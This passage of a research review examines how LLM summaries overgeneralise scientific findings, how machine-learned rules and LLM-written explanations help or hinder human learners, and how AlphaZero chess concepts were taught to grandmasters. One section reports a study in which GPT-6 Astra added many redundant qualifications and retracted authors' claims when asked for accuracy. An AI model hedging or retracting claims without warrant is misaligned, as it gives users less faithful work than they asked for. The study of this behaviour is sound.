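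The coders compared wording and did not judge whether the evidence supported the broader claim, so these figures do not measure how many summaries were false. For example, DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a finding about surgery for obesity but still specified "adults with obesity". That counts as an overgeneralisation, though the tense alone would mislead few readers. In a more worrying case, the original reported that two doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them and omitted the doses, the comparison and the time period.

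The originals are also an imperfect standard. More than half of the full set of 200 abstracts already contained a generalised conclusion, and the evidence may not have justified all of those conclusions.

### Tests of newer models

Developers have since replaced all the models in both studies. Nobody appears to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's test on current models, but two studies from October 2026 cover related tasks.

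*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined reports that AI systems wrote after searching for and citing many documents. For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent collected supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted the conclusion. An LLM judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (matched the evidence) to 5. A score of 3 or more meant that the conclusion was materially stronger or broader than the evidence.

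On one set of 65 research questions, 27 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored at least 3, compared with 52 per cent of Claude Opus 5.5's and 93 per cent of Gemini Deep Research's. Newer models evidently still overstate findings, and Claude's advantage in the 2025 study did not carry over to this task. The exact rates are uncertain because a human annotator who checked a sample of the judge's scores of 3 or more agreed with only 62 per cent of them.

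One cause was that the systems had not opened most of the pages they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19 per cent of them and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 per cent, and both relied on search results for the rest. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore had these two models write new reports, giving them the full documents, instructions to match each claim to the strength of its evidence, or both.

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna: claims scored 3 or more | Claude Sonnet 5: claims scored 3 or more |
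|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

Asking the model to be careful helped here, especially when it had the evidence. The instructions were more specific than the 2025 study's warning against inaccuracies, which may be part of why they helped.

Some current models make research claims too cautious. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked 12 models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38 per cent of the authors' claims and retracted another 8 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or narrowed 12 per cent and retracted almost none. When asked only to polish the paragraphs, the models added no more unsupported qualifications than the authors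 had. When asked to make the paragraphs scientifically accurate, GPT-6 Astra added many unsupported qualifications and retracted claims about as often as it did for peer review.

Some of this caution was justified. Two PhD students checked a sample of GPT-6 Astra's changes against the full papers and found that most of its retractions corrected overstated claims. But of 60 qualifications that three models added, both students judged 36 redundant and only 16 warranted. Four other PhD students found GPT-6 Astra's cautious versions harder to read than its polished ones. They answered every comprehension question correctly about both versions, so the questions were too easy to reveal any difference in understanding.

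Revising a paragraph for reviewers differs from simplifying it for the public, but a request for accuracy now seems more likely to produce too many qualifications than too few, at least from GPT-6 Astra. Too many could also fail a lay reader, because they may hide the finding.

### A question about scope

Ordinary comprehension questions can miss an overgeneralisation because the broad claim and the narrow one often lead to the same answer. Suppose the original text is "In a 12-week trial of 80 adults with mild asthma, the drug reduced symptoms more than a placebo did", and the simplified version is "The drug reduces asthma symptoms". Readers of both versions can correctly answer the question "What effect did the drug have?" Readers of the simplified version may do better, because they don't have to know what a placebo is.

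A better question would be "Does this study show that the drug helps children with severe asthma?", with the options "yes", "no, it shows that the drug does not help them" and "the study did not test this". The third is correct. Many readers of the simplified version would probably choose "yes", and they could not find the right answer in the text. This is a what-if question about a change of patient, but the reader has to recognise that the evidence does not answer it. A similar question could be about how certain the finding is.

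Some omissions should not count against a simplification. A reader who wants only the main result may not need the number of patients, but a reader whose child has severe asthma needs to know that the patients were adults with mild asthma. The test questions should therefore cover the decisions that readers are likely to make.

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people the more general question of how widely research conclusions applied. Each conclusion was written in the generic present tense, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". People rated each one on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the same conclusions.

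Across all these groups, generic conclusions scored about a third of a point higher than the other two kinds. Psychologists and biomedical researchers read generics more narrowly than lay people did, by 0.32 and 0.48 points, while both AI systems read them more broadly. A scientist could therefore approve a summary without noticing that lay readers will apply it to more people than the scientist does. Changing a generic to the past tense narrowed psychologists' interpretations more than lay people's, so changing the tense alone may not be enough for the public. Stating plainly who took part and who did not might work better.

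In a survey about which wording would best report a finding, 64 per cent of people chose "this study suggests" and 6 per cent chose a generic, which is a general claim without a qualifier. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52 per cent of the time. This fits the earlier finding that AI summaries tend to use generics, though a model's choice in a survey may not predict how it writes.

### Confidence after an easy text

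If a clear text helps readers understand, it should also make them more confident. They become overconfident only if their confidence rises by more than their performance justifies. Google's trial gives some reason to worry about this, because confidence rose significantly for biology and for literature and philosophy, the two areas where the published averages imply no overall gain in accuracy. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that higher confidence is not a good sign of better comprehension.

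But the trial cannot show how overconfident people were, because a rating of "somewhat confident" does not correspond to a particular chance of being right. Participants could instead have estimated the probability that each answer was correct. If a simplified text raised their average estimate from 60 to 70 per cent but their accuracy only from 44 to 48 per cent, their overconfidence would have grown from 16 to 22 percentage points.

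Older research on popular science is consistent with this. In 2017, Lisa Scharrer and colleagues reported that lay people agreed more with scientific claims, and were more confident in their judgements of them, after reading articles written for the public than after reading ones written for experts. Their greater confidence was not necessarily overconfidence, since some of the claims may have deserved agreement.

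In *ReLay* (2026), Chan, Han and colleagues measured how well people understood newer AI summaries and what they thought of them. Fifty lay people first read three expert-written summaries of medical reviews. For three other reviews, they questioned a chatbot based on GPT-5.2, which then wrote each of them a personalised summary. Average comprehension scores rose from 9.0 with the expert summaries to 9.8 with the personalised ones, which people also rated higher on all nine qualities, including how faithful they seemed. But the ratings were almost unrelated to comprehension, with correlations no larger than 0.08.

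The comparison does not isolate the effect of the AI summaries, because participants had also discussed each review with the chatbot, and everyone read the expert-written summaries first. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Yue Guo and others in which people rated AI and human summaries similarly but understood the human ones better. The results may differ because of the newer model, the personalisation or the chance to ask questions in Chan and colleagues' study.

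Readers also could not easily judge whether a summary was faithful. In a separate analysis, Chan and colleagues had an LLM judge check summaries claim by claim. For GPT-5.2 without personalisation, the abstract supported 98 per cent of the simplified claims, but passages from the medical literature supported only 64 per cent of the explanations the model had added. When the model received a profile of the reader, these figures fell to 95 and 51 per cent. An unsupported explanation may still be true, since the judge had only five passages to check it against. But a fidelity score based only on the original's content would miss these additions, which often make a text feel easy.

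Preferences have the same weakness as ratings. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from various scientific fields preferred AI simplifications for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements. Yet some noted that the text became easier but less exact when a general paraphrase replaced a term such as "NP-hard", which describes a precise kind of computational difficulty. A reader who did not know the term could not have noticed that the paraphrase was less exact.

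## Machine-learned rules taught to people

Readers' liking for an explanation is a poor guide to whether they learned from it. In 1988, Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, proposed a harder test for learning systems. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes his three standards. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbols that people can read. An ultra-strong learner also teaches people what it has learned, and they must then perform better than people who have only studied the data.

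Most machine learning meets only the weak standard. Formulas found by symbolic regression meet the strong one, but experimenters have hardly tested whether these formulas meet the third. The third standard is hard to meet because people can learn a lot from examples alone. If experimenters compare people who saw examples and a rule with people who saw neither, they may credit the rule with what people learned from the examples.

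### Inductive logic programming

Most attempts to meet Michie's ultra-strong standard have used inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules. The user supplies background facts along with positive and negative examples, and the system searches for a rule that covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Suppose the facts state who is whose father or mother, and the positive examples are pairs such as John and his grandson Harry. The system might learn this rule:

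*X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of someone who is a parent of Y.*

If nobody has supplied the concept "parent", the system has to invent it by grouping fathers with mothers. Because the system has no English word for it, it uses a label such as *p1*, and anyone reading the rule has to work out what *p1* means.

Such a rule is what the system computes, so it is faithful to the model, though an English translation of it may not be. This has made the method attractive to scientists. King describes how researchers used it to study how the structures of drugs similar to the antibiotic trimethoprim relate to their binding to an enzyme. Adam, a robot that ran its own experiments on yeast, also represented its hypotheses in logic. The trials on people have used simpler problems, mostly games and puzzles, for which the researchers knew the correct rule.

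### How to measure the effect of a rule

To apply Michie's standard, researchers randomly divide people into two groups. Both study the same examples, but only one also gets an explanation of the learned rule. Everyone then answers new questions without looking back. If *T* is the mean score of the people taught by the machine and *U* is the mean score of those who studied unaided, the effect of the explanation is

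*E* = *T* − *U*

Suppose the test has ten questions. Four people who studied only the examples score 5, 6, 6 and 7, so *U* is 6. Four who also got the rule score 7, 8, 8 and 9, so *T* is 8 and *E* is +2. If everyone would have scored 3 before the lesson, the taught group improved by 5 points, but the examples alone account for 3 of those points.

*E* can also be negative. If four other people get a confusing version of the rule and score 4, 5, 5 and 6, their mean is 5 and *E* is −1, so the explanation was harmful. With so few people, either result could be chance, so a system passes only if *E* is positive and statistically significant.

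### The first demonstration

Muggleton and colleagues modelled their measure of understanding on reading comprehension tests for schoolchildren. Participants studied a logic program and then answered questions about what followed from it. In an experiment on family relations, people understood a program better when they recognised the concept behind it, and those who took longer to read it tended to understand it less. Programs with unnamed concepts and the program for "ancestor", whose definition refers to itself, were harder to follow.

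A second experiment tested Michie's ultra-strong standard with a chemistry task. Participants had to learn when a relation called "exo" held between items with codes such as *ab* and *ag*. It held if two steps connected the items through a third, and each step could be either of two basic relations. The grandparent rule has the same structure, with "father" and "mother" as the basic relations. Participants could not work out the rule from the examples, but they applied it correctly once they had the definition learned by Metagol, an inductive logic programming system.

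This was the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. It shows that some rules are hard to discover but easy to use. Such rules are the most favourable case for an explanation, because people who study alone make almost no progress. The participants were also unusually well prepared. In their slides, Muggleton and colleagues describe them as 43 cognitive science undergraduates with a good background in Prolog, the language in which Metagol writes its rules.

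### Explanations that made players worse

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) applies the same approach to noughts and crosses. The system learned how the first player can win in one, two or three moves. Its rules use the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty.

In three preliminary trials, with undergraduates, German school pupils and online workers, explanations of these rules had no consistent effect. Many adults already played noughts and crosses well, and the information seemed to overwhelm the pupils. Ai and colleagues therefore disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Few people notice that every position corresponds to one in noughts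 and crosses.

Ninety online workers chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, then took a second test on rotated or reflected versions of the first 15. During training, everyone learned which of two moves was right, and the taught group also saw text and pictures explaining why. The main analysis covered the 58 people whose scores on the first test were close to average, 29 in each group.

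| Position | Learned rule | Result for the taught group |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete a line | No significant benefit |
| Win in two moves | Make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none | Better than self-study (*p* = .028) |
| Win in three moves | Make a move that gives you one pair; when your opponent blocks it, make the two-pair move | Worse after the explanations (*p* = .005) |

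The two-move rule works because an opponent can block only one of the two pairs. It is short and saves the player from working through every possible reply. The three-move rule contains the two-move rule and adds conditions on the moves before it.

People helped by the two-move rule may still have been unable to state it. In another group of online workers, only 2 of 37 descriptions of this strategy by taught participants were high quality, compared with 1 of 33 by people who had studied alone. Nobody, taught or untaught, gave a high-quality description of the three-move strategy.

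### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues explained these results with a "cognitive window", a limit on how complex a rule can be compared with solving the task without it. The concept develops Michie's "human window", the class of programs that people can follow without too much memory or calculation.

The first concerns learning the rule. Ai and colleagues assume that learners search through possible rules much as the machine does. In this game, the machine builds each clause of a rule from one of four templates, then fills up to three slots, each with one of two basic concepts. This gives 4 × 2³ = 32 possible clauses, so 32² = 1,024 possible rules have two clauses and about a million have four. The full three-move rule has seven clauses, so it is one of about 34 billion possibilities. If there are more possible rules than a group of people can search, they learn only part of the rule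 and the explanation does harm.

The second condition is that using the rule must take less mental effort than solving the problem from the basic rules of the game. Otherwise, the explanation cannot help. Ai and colleagues estimate this effort by counting the symbols a person must keep in mind. A noughts and crosses board counts as 10 symbols, one for the board and one for each square. Working out a single move takes 34: 12 for the question, 21 for the move with the boards before and after it, and 1 for confirming the answer. The one-move rule fails this condition because it just restates how to win.

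Only the two-move rule meets both conditions, so the theory fits the results, but it has not yet had an independent test. Ai and colleagues inferred the limits on what people could learn (two clauses for online workers and four for students) from what participants in the same study wrote about their strategies, then used those limits to explain why the three-move rule had failed. With only three rules, many other theories would also fit, including the simple one that people do badly on hard problems when they have too little time and too much to read.

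The evidence of harm is somewhat stronger than the evidence of benefit. A common correction for testing three kinds of position requires *p* to be below about .017, which the result for harm meets (.005) but the result for benefit does not (.028). A second sample, of students, can't settle the matter because only nine students were in the performance analysis, seven taught and two untaught.

### The order of lessons

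A long rule that overwhelms people might be easier to learn if a teacher introduces its parts one at a time. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tested this with merge sort, which puts a list in order by repeatedly merging short sorted lists into longer ones. To merge two lists of fruit arranged by weight, for example, one compares the lightest fruit in each, moves the lighter one to a new list, and repeats until one list is empty. The rest of the other list then goes at the end of the new list.

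Participants could not see how much each piece of fruit weighed, so they had to compare pieces on a balance. Half learned to merge before they practised sorting, and half practised sorting first. Within each half, some also received explanations of merging based on rules learned by a version of Metagol. Ai and colleagues recruited 124 online workers and analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to average. These 79 were in three groups of 20 and one of 19.

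The test gave a perfectly ordered list a score of 1 and gave partial credit for nearly correct lists. For example, putting six pieces of fruit in the order 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5 scored 0.657. People who had learned merging first sorted significantly better (*F* = 10.4, *p* = .001). The explanations did not significantly affect merging or sorting.

The order of lessons therefore seems to have mattered more than the explanations did. However, every group took the sorting test last. People who learned merging first took it almost straight after practising sorting, while those who learned sorting first had a lesson and a test on merging in between, so some of their disadvantage may have come from forgetting.

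Ai and colleagues had predicted that the explanations would not improve merging, because the learned rule took no less mental effort to use than the basic solution. The result is consistent with the cognitive window, but finding no effect in groups of 20 is weak support for any theory.

They also compared each person's sequence of weighings with 24 sorting algorithms to see whether the lessons had changed people's strategies. Among people who learned merging first, those without explanations used something like merge sort in 10 per cent of their test answers, compared with 2.5 per cent for those with explanations. The group with explanations used quick sort, another efficient method, more often in the test (23.8 per cent of answers) than in training (17.5 per cent). Ai and colleagues see this as evidence that explanations help people adapt their strategies. But the changes are small, and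 it is odd that explaining how to merge led people towards a method that does not involve merging.

### Explanations written by language models

In the game and sorting studies, experts wrote templates to turn each rule into English, which takes new work for every subject. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tried to automate this step with language models and tested whether people could apply what they learned to other subjects.

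Participants had to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit based on the network of chemical reactions in *E. coli*. They could test the circuit by supplying power to one of its cables. If the bulb lit, the fault was among the gates that the test bypassed, and if it stayed dark, the fault was among the others. The best first test divides the gates that could be faulty as evenly as possible. With eight such gates, a test that separates four from four provides 1 bit of information, two from six provides 0.81, and one from seven provides 0.54. Participants' scores depended on how much information their chosen test provided, with the best available test scoring 1.

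The explanations came from a pipeline with four steps:

1. Hopper, an inductive logic programming system, learned five short programs that together choose the best test.
2. Two language models trained on computer code described the programs in plain English.
3. Another language model, DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, combined the descriptions into an explanation for people without technical knowledge.
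4. Three LLM judges (DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini) scored the explanations from 1 to 10. The researchers checked the top quarter for errors and chose one for each of three lessons.

Ai and colleagues recruited 150 people online and excluded six who took too long. Of the other 144, 40 studied without explanations, 62 received explanations from the pipeline, and 42 received short ones written by experts. All three groups got feedback on their answers during the lessons, and the two groups with explanations also saw highlights on the circuit diagrams.

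Everyone then chose the first test in 15 new problems: five about circuits, five about finding a blockage in a system of water pipes, and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The lessons had covered only circuits, so the last two sets measured whether people could transfer what they had learned. The same strategy works in all three sets, because a good first test always eliminates about half the possibilities.

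The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits (*p* = .32), water pipes (*p* = .85) or lists (*p* = .41). Ai and colleagues had registered these comparisons in advance, and by this measure neither kind of explanation met Michie's standard. The explanations may still have had a moderate effect, since groups of this size can be too small to detect one.

### Can the subgroup results be trusted?

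Ai and colleagues then looked for people whom the explanations might have helped. They divided participants by their score on the first trial into 56 who started well and 88 who did not. Among the 56, expert-written explanations led to better results on circuits than self-study did, with a large difference of 1.08 standard deviations (*d*). Explanations from the pipeline made no significant difference (*p* = .75). For the other two subjects, similar results appeared only after Ai and colleagues also divided people by reading time.

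| Subject | Subgroup | Expert text compared with self-study | Expert text compared with pipeline text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Started well | *d* = 1.08, *p* = .046 | *d* = 0.97, *p* = .038 |
| Lists | Started well and read for longer | *d* = 1.35, *p* = .046 | *d* = 1.31, *p* = .046 |
| Water pipes, difficult problems only | Started well and read quickly | *d* = 1.26, *p* = .052 | *d* = 0.93, *p* = .046 |

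These results justify another trial, but they don't establish that short explanations help able learners. Ai and colleagues call them exploratory, and there were 24 possible subgroups to examine: two levels of starting score, two of reading time, three subjects, and either all problems or only difficult ones. If explanations had no effect, about one in 20 comparisons would still be significant at the usual level. The *p*-values allow for several comparisons within a subgroup, but apparently not for the choice of subgroup. It is also suspicious that the benefit appeared among slow readers for lists but quick readers for water pipes, because although each result could be explained afterwards, few people would have predicted both.

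The samples are also small. If the 56 good starters were split among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the result for circuits is based on two groups of about 16 people each. In that case, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.8 standard deviations. That range doesn't account for the search through subgroups, which tends to pick out exaggerated effects.

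Another problem is that Ai and colleagues identified good starters by their score on the first trial, and a single trial is a noisy measure of ability. That trial also seems to have been the first of the 15 test problems, which came after the lessons. If so, the explanations could already have affected the score, and the people who "started well" with an expert's text may differ from those who started well without one. A test before the lessons would provide a proper baseline.

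The result for circuits deserves the most weight of the three, because it relied on dividing the participants only once and the interaction between starting score and type of explanation was significant (*p* = .021). It also fits the earlier finding that a short rule can help where a complicated one does not. The highlights on the diagrams probably don't explain the result, because the pipeline group saw them too.

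### What the LLM judges preferred

The LLM judges had given the pipeline's explanations high scores and, under most of the conditions tested, preferred them to explanations that a language model wrote without help from the coding models. When Ai and colleagues applied the pipeline to the Island Game and to merging, the judges also preferred its explanations to the templates from the earlier studies. The judges described the templates as lacking context and depth, but templates such as "You select this territory and obtain 2 pairs", followed by the names of the resources, had helped people find wins in two moves.

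In the circuits trial, a high score from three LLM judges did not guarantee any measurable benefit to people. The evidence that the judges' ratings failed to predict what people learned is less direct, because the judges used the expert-written explanations as reference answers and never scored them. Also, nobody has given people the pipeline's explanations of the Island Game, which might work even better than the templates.

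One likely reason is that the judges were asked to consider depth, creativity and level of detail, but were not asked to consider how much a learner could take in. For the third lesson, the experts' explanation has 38 words, and its main advice is to choose the test for which the smaller group of gates is largest. The pipeline's version gives the same advice in more than 300 words and introduces four imaginary tools, including a "Circuit Divider" and a "Group Size Calculator". Ai and colleagues suggest that such explanations require more effort from people than the task itself, as the cognitive window would predict.

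The judges also missed errors. One explanation, written without the coding models, told people to count the gates before and after a test point along the path to the bulb. This works when the gates are in a single line but not when the circuit branches. The judges gave it 8, 6 and 9 out of 10. The researchers left it out of the trial after their own check.

But an error seems to have got past that check too. The rule that Hopper learned puts a gate in the first group if all its current passes through the test point. The pipeline's explanation for the second lesson instead describes gates on the other side of the test point, which get all their power from it. This makes no difference in a single line of gates, because both descriptions divide the line at the same place.

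The pipeline's explanation can mislead people when the circuit has a bypass. Suppose gate 1 feeds gates 2 and 3, gate 2 also feeds gate 3, and gate 3 feeds the bulb. Each gate needs current from all its incoming cables. If a person powers the cable between gates 2 and 3 and the bulb lights, gate 2 must be faulty, because a fault in gate 1 would still leave gate 3 without current from the bypass cable between them. The learned rule correctly separates gate 2 from gates 1 and 3, but the pipeline's explanation puts no gate in the first group because gate 3 also gets power from gate 1. A person who followed the explanation would conclude that the test reveals nothing.

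One of the two circuits in that lesson was meant to teach people about bypasses. Feedback on their answers may have corrected the mistake for some people, or left them more confused. So the pipeline's explanations may have failed because they were too long, because one was wrong, or both. To separate these causes, researchers would have to test a long, correct explanation.

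## Chess concepts taught to grandmasters by example

In the circuits trial, the pipeline's explanations were long, and at least one seems to have been wrong. Teaching only by example avoids errors in written explanations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) taught four of the world's best chess players this way in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. The knowledge was apparently new to these experts, whereas most other trials have taught novices something that experts already knew.

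The concepts came from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Given a position, its neural network suggests moves and estimates the likely result. A search procedure then uses the network to explore possible continuations and choose the most promising one. Thomas McGrath and colleagues had already found, in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), that many human chess concepts could be predicted from the network's internal activity. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not have.

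### A concept as a direction

When AlphaZero processes a position, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers. Layer 19, one of the two layers that Schut and colleagues searched, produces 16,384. The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights *v* of the same length. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. The weights define a direction, and the score rises as the network's activity moves in that direction. Each direction resembles a sparse-autoencoder feature, but Schut and colleagues found it by comparing lines of play.

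From any position, the search procedure produces one line that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. If a concept explains the preference, its score should be at least as high along the preferred line. With *z*ₜ⁺ as the activity after *t* moves of the preferred line and *z*ₜ⁻ as the activity after *t* moves of a rejected one, the condition for every *t* is

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻

Suppose the activity had only three numbers. Along the preferred line they are (5, 2, 1) and then (6, 1, 3), and along the rejected line they are (4, 3, 1) and then (2, 1, 4). The direction (1, 0, 0) picks out the first number, which is higher along the preferred line both times (5 against 4, then 6 against 2). A concept can also be something to avoid, such as losing a piece, in which case the value should be lower along the preferred line.

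Many directions can satisfy these conditions. Excluding the all-zero direction, which meets them trivially, Schut and colleagues looked for the one whose weights had the smallest total absolute value, because this leaves most weights at zero. They also added rejected lines that branched off later in the preferred line, which made it harder for a direction to fit by accident. The method assumes that a concept corresponds to a single direction, so it would miss concepts that the network encodes in more complicated ways.

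To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of chess strength, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61 per cent against the weaker one.

### Teachable and new

Most of the directions found this way were familiar, or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove them.

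The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each direction, the researchers collected more positions that met its conditions, called prototypes. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. The researchers trained it to copy the final version's moves on some prototypes, tested it on others, and compared this with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. If the direction represented something useful, the student should learn more from the prototypes than from the random positions. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

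The second filter tested whether the concept was new to people. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the main patterns of activity in each set. They rebuilt each direction from a limited number of these patterns, and kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns gave a more accurate result than the grandmasters' for every number of patterns they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates passed both filters.

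The second filter is only an approximate test of novelty. A direction could pass even if it was present in human games, as long as it was easier to rebuild from AlphaZero's games. Grandmasters may also know ideas that rarely appear in their games.

### The test on grandmasters

The four participants were all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. The test had three phases:

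1. The players chose moves in 12 or 16 positions, normally four for each concept.
2. They studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
3. They chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were or which positions belonged together. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that the players worked at home, with two hours for each test and one hour for studying. A correct move counted as wrong if the player's reasoning was wrong.

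| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The 15 in the fourth row may be a misprint for 16, because the paper gives that player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16 but not 7 of 15. Either way, the overall success rate rose from 25 per cent to about 47 per cent.

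### A bishop that goes back

For one concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in none of four puzzles before studying and in two of four afterwards. In one of the puzzles he missed, he moved a bishop to e3, a good central square, as most strong players would. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5 instead (9.Bg5).

The bishop on g5 bothers Black, who can drive it away by advancing a pawn one square to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen. Each side has used one extra move, so the position is the same as if the bishop had gone straight to e3, except that Black's pawn is now on h6.

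This pawn matters four moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. By the usual count, White loses 9 points and gains 6, a trade that players learn to avoid. But the pawn's advance has weakened the shelter around Black's king, so the trade favors White. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would lose.

In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn near its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the idea common to both puzzles as improving the placement of pieces while preparing an unconventional long-term sacrifice. They admit that this description may not fully capture the concept and that it is unclear exactly what the two puzzles share.

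### How much the scores show

Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas in chess, but combining them in this kind of position seems to have been new. If world champions missed the plan and later found similar ones, they probably learned something that ordinary training had not taught them. Few other tests of explanations can support a claim like this, because their participants could have learned the same thing from a textbook.

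The statistical evidence is weak, however. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If studying had no effect, rises and falls would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11 per cent of the time. This calculation ignores the size of the changes. Schut and colleagues include it, and report a significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But whole-number changes with that average and that split must have a standard error of at least 0.3, so the evidence is weaker than they report. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

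The study also had no control group, unlike the trials of machine-learned rules. The players may have done better because the second set of puzzles happened to be easier, or because they had learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think players at this level are less susceptible to it because they routinely look for unusual ideas.

The experiment on the student network gives some reason to suspect that the grandmasters' improvement was not entirely specific to the concepts they studied. Training on a concept's prototypes also improved the student's play in random positions, so some of what it learned was general. Schut and colleagues could detect this because they also trained the student on random positions. The equivalent for people would be to have some grandmasters study random AlphaZero moves. Since each player studied different concepts,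 an easier check would have been to test every player on another player's concepts too.

The study measured success by a kind of forward simulation, in which players had to choose AlphaZero's move and got no credit for a different strong move. AlphaZero plays better than any human, so agreeing with it more often probably means playing better chess, but the study did not test whether the players won more games.

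A larger experiment with a control group suggests that people can learn a machine's discovery by watching. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), 1,155 people chose paths through networks of links that added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. The researchers created 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first eight players were machines that had learned the strategy in training. Players in later generations each chose a player from the previous generation, then watched and copied that player's moves.

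In the populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the 15 populations that started with machines, at least one person in the next generation always learned it, and it survived to the end in nine of them. Every network was new, so players could not succeed by memorising a path. These results are much stronger evidence that people learned something from the machines' examples. But the participants were not experts, and the strategy was simple enough to state in a sentence.

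### Teaching without words

Examples can convey a pattern that nobody knows how to describe. Schut and colleagues argue that any description of a new concept will make it sound like an old one, because existing words refer to existing ideas. Any grandmaster would find "provoke a weakness, then sacrifice the queen" familiar, but couldn't tell from it when the plan works. A set of positions includes those details, and strong players are used to learning from puzzles.

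Examples do not show which details matter, though. A player might conclude from the bishop puzzle that White should provoke a pawn move whenever possible, or that queen sacrifices are better than they look. Grandmasters can test such ideas by working out what would happen if the pawn had not moved. Most people could not, so they would probably need an explanation as well. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, which would help them learn why their preferred move fails.

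Learners also may not be able to pass on what they have learned. In Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment, about 30 to 50 per cent of people in each later generation of the populations with machines mentioned accepting losses when they described their strategy, compared with almost nobody in the other populations. The researchers could check these descriptions because they knew the strategy. The grandmasters also described their thinking, but there was no correct statement of the concept to compare their descriptions with.

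### Checking a concept that has no name

Faithfulness is also hard to check without a correct statement of the concept. If researchers claim that a direction represents control of the centre, people can mark the positions in which White controls the centre and see whether the direction gives them high scores. When the concept has no name, people can only use the direction itself to decide which positions contain it. The new puzzles in the final test came from the same direction as the ones the players had studied, so the test could not show whether that direction mixed two ideas.

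Researchers can still test whether AlphaZero uses a direction by strengthening it in the network and seeing whether the program's moves change. The direction doesn't need a name for this, but the 2023 version of the study reports such a test only for concepts that people had already named. Even if an unnamed direction passed, a player might have learned something else from the examples. Researchers could check this by showing the player new pairs of lines and asking which one contains more of the concept. If the answers matched the direction's scores, the player would have learned roughly what the direction measures, even if nobody could put it into words.

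Schut and colleagues also looked for statistical links between their directions and named concepts. The direction behind the bishop puzzle was linked to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links give a rough idea of the concept but are well short of a definition.

Press and Golubev (2026) avoid the problem in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* by starting with explicit definitions. A language model writes short programs that test whether a position has some property, such as an advantage in material. They keep the properties that are more common in winning positions than in losing ones. To explain why one move is better than another, they select properties that tend to be present after the better move and absent after the worse one.

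Because each property is explicit, researchers can test it on new positions. Some of these are nearby positions, in which a player makes the better move but later throws away the advantage. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the original positions but was also true of the nearby ones, so it did not explain the advantage. A property's score is its accuracy on the group of positions where it is least accurate. Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1 per cent when it simply proposed properties for each move and 29.6 per cent with the new method, the best of eight models.

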